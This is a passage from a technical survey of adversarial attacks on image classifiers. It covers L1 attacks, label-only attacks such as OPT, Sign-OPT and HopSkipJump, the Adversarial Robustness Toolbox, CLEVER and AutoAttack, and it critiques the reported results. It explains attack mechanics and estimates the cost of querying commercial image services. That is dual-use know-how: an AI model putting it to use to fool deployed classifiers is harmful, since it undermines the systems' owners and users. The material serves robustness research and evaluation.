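Two problems weaken the study. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the strength its designers had reported, so EAD may have faced a weaker defence. Some of the distortion figures must also be wrong. For one MNIST setting, the paper reports a mean L1 of 0.266 and a mean L2 of 2.730, but the L1 norm of a change can never be smaller than its L2 norm. The study is therefore not reliable evidence of how large a change EAD needed.

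### Stronger L1 attacks

EAD remained one of the leading L1 attacks until about 2021. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) explained why PGD had done worse than EAD under L1. Earlier L1 versions of PGD first shrank a change to fit the L1 limit and then clipped the pixels to between 0 and 1, which often left part of the permitted change unused. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, finds the nearest image that meets both conditions. As it runs, it also adjusts its step size and the number of pixels it changes.

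They compared the attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attack, with an L1 limit of 12. L1-APGD reduced every network's accuracy more than EAD did, by 2.6 to 17.9 percentage points, although EAD ran for 9,000 iterations and L1-APGD for about 1,000. The accuracy of one network trained against L-infinity changes fell from 88.7 per cent to 12.5 under EAD and 4.9 under L1-APGD. The comparison favours L1-APGD in one respect, because L1-APGD searches within a fixed limit while EAD looks for the smallest change it can find.

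*AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), avoids that problem by scoring each attack on how close it comes to the smallest changes found by any attack tested. EAD came fifth among L1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet it scored 90.7 per cent, compared with 98 for the leader, L1-APGD, and took about a fourteenth as long. It was further behind on CIFAR-10, with about 70 per cent compared with 93.2 for PDPGD, the leader. These scores are for the best implementation of EAD; the one in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was among the five worst L1 entries on CIFAR-10. The benchmark allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, far fewer than EAD's original settings use.

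In *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether L1 attacks succeed because they concentrate their changes. They capped how much any one value could change while keeping the L1 limit fixed, using L1-APGD and two other recent attacks, but not EAD. In 18 tests on ordinary networks, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97 per cent of the attacks' success and nearly tripled the number of values carrying the change. Large changes to a few pixels are therefore mostly unnecessary against an undefended network.

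By contrast, on the two networks trained against L-infinity changes, L1-APGD lost more than 5 per cent of its success under every cap Shirian and colleagues tried. This fits the Madry result, since such training protects a network against small changes across the whole image but leaves it exposed to large changes in a few places. The study also complicates Sharma and Chen's argument about visibility, because capping L1-APGD's changes at 4/255 on an ordinary ImageNet network lowered a learned measure of perceptual distance by about 68 per cent. By that measure, the spread-out changes were less noticeable, although no people judged the images.

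### Resisting several norms at once

A network that resists one kind of change may fail against another, so researchers also report "union accuracy", the share of images a network classifies correctly under all three of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), a defence that routes each image among several expert networks, reached 18.23 per cent on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The two earlier methods it was compared with reached 15.86 and 15.21 per cent. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its union accuracy was 39.65 per cent, while its accuracy on unaltered images was 73.58 per cent.

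Adding more attacks to the training does not reliably solve the problem, because training against one attack can make a network less resistant to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones that alter an image in ways other than adding a small change to each pixel. When a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L-infinity changes was trained further against one attack, its resistance to others often fell, and the losses outweighed the gains overall. Training against norm-limited changes helped against most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks tended to weaken resistance to norm-limited ones.

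The limit on the size of the change matters as well as the norm used to measure it. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring accuracy over a range of sizes in four norms: L1, L2, L-infinity and the number of changed values. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of defended networks, tests each network at a single size. When Scionis and colleagues varied that size, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

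## How was the work extended and used after 2018?

ZOO and AutoZOOM need a model's scores, but many services return only a label, so from 2018 Chen and his collaborators worked on label-only attacks. Meanwhile, their earlier methods were added to software libraries and used in robustness studies.

### Getting a slope from a label

When the model returns only a label, almost every small change to the image leaves that label the same, so the estimated slopes are zero. The C&W penalty becomes a step function, with one value where the label is "bagel" and another where it is not.

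The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) was the first label-only attack to work on ImageNet, and it does not use slopes. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. It then takes a random sideways step and a small step towards the original photograph, and keeps the new image if the label is still wrong. Repeating this moves the image along the boundary between right and wrong labels until it resembles the original. The method is simple but slow, because it makes no use of the steps it rejects.

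Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, with Chen among the authors, found a quantity that does have a slope. Their attack, OPT, searches over directions instead of images. For a direction θ from the original image x, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

This is the distance to the decision boundary along θ, and the attacker can measure it using only labels. Suppose the classifier labels the image "bagel" at a distance of 3 and "pretzel" at 4. The attacker queries the image at 3.5, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001. If the attacker then tilts the direction slightly and the distance falls from 3.62 to 3.60, the tilt helped. OPT uses these distances in the same kind of random-direction estimate that AutoZOOM applies to scores, averaging 20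 directions per step.

Cheng and colleagues proved that, if g is smooth, the attack approaches a point where the slope of g is close to zero. This point may be only a local minimum, but the proof was the first convergence guarantee for a label-only attack.

They compared the attacks on 100 images from each dataset. On MNIST, OPT reached a mean L2 distortion of 1.05 after 51,683 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 1.11 after 143,357. The query counts were much closer on ImageNet, where OPT reached 3.11 after 237,342 queries and Boundary Attack reached 3.77 after 260,797. The paper's claim of three to four times fewer queries therefore fits only MNIST. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, OPT ended with slightly larger distortion than Boundary Attack.

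OPT also works on models without gradients, such as gradient-boosted decision trees. These add up the outputs of many small trees that split on thresholds, so their output changes in jumps. On a boosted-tree classifier with 98.09 per cent accuracy on MNIST, OPT found adversarial examples with a mean L2 distortion of 0.61 after about 5,000 queries. Attacking the neural network in the same paper took more queries and larger changes to the images.

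### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

OPT needs many queries because it runs a binary search for every direction it tries. In *Sign-OPT* (2019), Cheng, Singh and colleagues, again including Chen, noticed that the attacker only needs to know whether a new direction is better, which one query can show. The attacker tilts the direction slightly and queries the model at the old boundary distance. If the label is already wrong there, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise it is farther away.

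At each step, Sign-OPT tests 200 small random changes to the search direction, adds those that helped and subtracts those that did not. It then moves in the resulting direction and measures the new distance by binary search. The table gives the untargeted results on ImageNet, including the share of images with L2 distortion below 3.0.

| Attack | Mean L2, 30,000 queries | Below 3.0 | Mean L2, 160,000 queries | Below 3.0 |
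|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 17.40 | 16.6% | 4.62 | 41.6% |
| OPT | 16.77 | 14% | 4.27 | 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 2.99 | 50% | 1.21 | 90% |

Cheng, Singh and colleagues reported that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries overall. The improvement over OPT is convincing because both attacks minimise the same distance, but some of the other baselines look weak. Sign-OPT even beat C&W on CIFAR-10, with a mean L2 of 0.13 against 0.25. C&W had scored 0.10 on the same network design in the OPT paper, so the later C&W run was probably poorly tuned.

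The convergence theorem also has little practical use. Its error bound contains the term d/√Q, where d is the number of input values and Q is the number of tilts per step. Making that term small for a 224 by 224 colour image would take more than 20 billion tilts per step, but Sign-OPT uses 200.

The strongest rival, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), had appeared a few months earlier. It also gets one yes-or-no answer from each query. The attack starts at a point on the boundary, tries at least 100 small random steps, and uses the answers to estimate the direction that leads most directly into the wrong class. It then moves in that direction and returns to the boundary by binary search.

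Jianbo Chen and colleagues also tested OPT and got worse results than the OPT paper had reported. In all 12 of their L2 tests, OPT had a larger median distortion than Boundary Attack after 20,000 queries, although it had a smaller one after 5,000 queries in every untargeted test. Boundary Attack's median on ImageNet was 2.71, so more than half the images had a distortion below 3.0. The Sign-OPT paper found that Boundary Attack got only 16.6 per cent of images below 3.0 after 30,000 queries on a network of the same design. Differences in settings probably explain much of this discrepancy, and they make it uncertain how many queries OPT saves over Boundary Attack.

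In an appendix covering MNIST and CIFAR-10, Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump need a comparable number of queries, so Sign-OPT has no 5- to 10-fold advantage over HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with less distortion.

### Where label-only attacks stand now

In December 2025, Xu, Cheng and colleagues added momentum to this approach in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their ARS-OPT still minimises the boundary distance and uses Sign-OPT's one-query test, but it estimates the slope at a point slightly ahead in the direction of its recent steps. One variant, ARS-OPT-S, searches a reduced space of 56 by 56 colour pixels. Another, PARS-OPT, is also guided by the gradients of substitute models. The table shows mean L2 distortion on 1,000 ImageNet images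 for two networks. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that also searches a reduced space.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
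| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |

Sign-OPT beats HopSkipJump in three of the four columns but is far behind the best methods. Momentum alone does not always help, since plain ARS-OPT trails Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. The largest gains come from shrinking the search space, as AutoZOOM had done for score-based attacks, or from using substitute models.

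L-infinity attacks have moved further from Chen's methods. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) credits OPT with pioneering the optimisation approach, but finds that attacks which try to recover a gradient struggle under that norm. RayS, a 2020 attack, raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of increases and decreases by reversing the direction of the change in blocks of pixels. Like OPT, it measures the distance to the boundary, but it does not estimate a gradient.

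RayS was built for untargeted attacks. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed in *GuidedRay* that, for targeted attacks, even finding a usable starting pattern is hard. On ImageNet, patterns pointing towards a picture of the target class reached that class in only 10 per cent of trials, and patterns pointing towards unrelated pictures did so in 0.5 per cent. GuidedRay therefore generates varied patterns from pictures of the target class, checks each with one query, and starts RayS's search from the first that succeeds. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks tested at every query limit from 500 to 5,000.

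### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) as open source at the RSA security conference in 2018, according to slides presented to LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's AI body. ART is a Python library that gives attacks, defences and metrics a common interface, so that a developer can run many attacks on one model without rewriting each one.

Chen is connected to ART mainly through his methods. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), by Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, documents EAD and ZOO, as well as CLEVER, a robustness score he helped to develop. Pin-Yu Chen is not one of the paper's 12 authors; the Chen listed is Bryant Chen of IBM's Almaden laboratory.

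According to its release notes, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox added EAD in version 0.5.0, ZOO and Boundary Attack in version 0.8.0, HopSkipJump in version 0.10.0 and Sign-OPT in version 1.11.0. As of June 2026, its documentation listed all five attacks, but neither AutoZOOM nor the original OPT. Version 1.20.0 added GREAT Score, a newer robustness metric that Chen co-authored.

IBM moved ART to LF AI in July 2020, according to the Linux Foundation. IBM Research says on its *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page that its own team leads development. As of June 2026, the latest version was 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025. pepy.tech counted about 1.9 million total downloads, including automated ones. ART makes an attack easy to run but does not guarantee that it is implemented well, as AttackBench's low ranking of ART's EAD code showed.

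### CLEVER: a score that needs no attack

A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues, including Chen, tried to measure robustness without running an attack. Suppose a network's bagel logit for an image exceeds its pretzel logit by 3, and changes near the image can reduce that gap by at most 2 per unit of L2 distortion. Then a change with L2 distortion below 1.5 cannot make the network classify the bagel as a pretzel.

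The steepest slope near the image is hard to find. CLEVER computes gradients at many random nearby points, records the largest in each batch, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the true maximum. The score is the lead divided by that estimate. CLEVER needs the model's gradients, so it is a tool for the model's owner.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Ian Goodfellow objected that CLEVER estimates a robustness bound but does not guarantee it. If a model's output rises like a staircase, nearly every sampled point lies on a flat step. CLEVER then measures almost no slope and overestimates robustness, even though a small change to the input could cross several steps. Defences that hide gradients can produce this kind of surface. Weng and colleagues responded by extending CLEVER to use an approximate gradient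 for input transformations that have none. The extension handles known transformations, but its score is still an estimate.

### What replaced ZOO and EAD in standard tests

Chen and several of the same colleagues used these tools to compare networks without defences. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet models with attacks that included C&W and EAD, and measured transfer between all 306 ordered pairs. Smaller changes could generally fool the more accurate models, and architecture affected robustness more than size did. Most adversarial examples transferred only within a family of similar networks, although those made on the VGG family transferred more widely. Because the study covered only undefended models, it shows a pattern among existing designs and does not prove that higher accuracy must reduce robustness.

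AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), is now the usual test for defended models. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, and a third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured lower robustness than the published figure for all but one of more than 50 models. RobustBench uses it as the standard test for its L-infinity and L2 rankings.

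AutoAttack's fourth member is Square Attack, a score-based attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019). It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the scores improve. Because it uses no gradients, it can expose a defence that merely hides them. ZOO could in principle do the same and might have been used instead, but Square Attack needs far fewer queries. EAD is not used in these rankings, which do not include L1.

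### Training language models without backpropagation

The random-direction estimates behind AutoZOOM and NES have also been used to fine-tune large language models. Ordinary fine-tuning uses backpropagation, which has to keep every layer's intermediate results in memory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, which avoids this by shifting all the weights along a random direction, then the opposite way, and comparing the model's error in the two positions. The difference determines which way the optimiser moves the weights. On one 80-gigabyte processor, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion for ordinary fine-tuning.

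The MeZO paper traces its estimator to a method that James Spall published in 1992, not to ZOO, and none of its authors worked on the IBM attacks. In 2024, a year after MeZO appeared, Chen and Sijia Liu, another author of Sign-OPT, co-authored *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning*, a benchmark that compares MeZO's basic method with several alternatives. One of these is a sign-based method that Liu, Chen and two colleagues had developed in 2019 and applied to score-based attacks on images.

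### Would a real attacker do this?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that people who want to defeat a machine-learning system mostly use simple tricks, and that security teams therefore give adversarial examples low priority. Label-only attacks are a partial answer to this objection because they need no weights or scores. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls the label-only setting the most practical black-box setting for the same reason, and uses RayS and two other label-only attacks. However, a criminal may still have easier options than an attack that needs little access.

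Price is a weaker objection to Sign-OPT than it was to ZOO. Sign-OPT's 30,000 queries would cost $72 at the $2.40 per thousand once quoted for Clarifai, and would take about 17 minutes at the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019. Detection is a more serious problem for the attacker, who sends thousands of nearly identical images. Jianbo Chen and colleagues point out that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and block them.

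The usual argument for these attacks is that they are useful as tests even if criminals never run them. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presents Sign-OPT as a tool for evaluating robustness, and Jianbo Chen and colleagues recommend HopSkipJump as a first check on new defences. A model's owner can send any number of queries without being blocked, but the owner of a neural network also has its weights and can run a white-box attack, which is usually faster. Label-only attacks are most useful to an owner when gradients are missing or misleading. Defensive distillation, for example, hides gradients, but Brendel and colleagues showed that it did not stop Boundary Attack. Boosted trees have no gradients for a white-box attack to follow.
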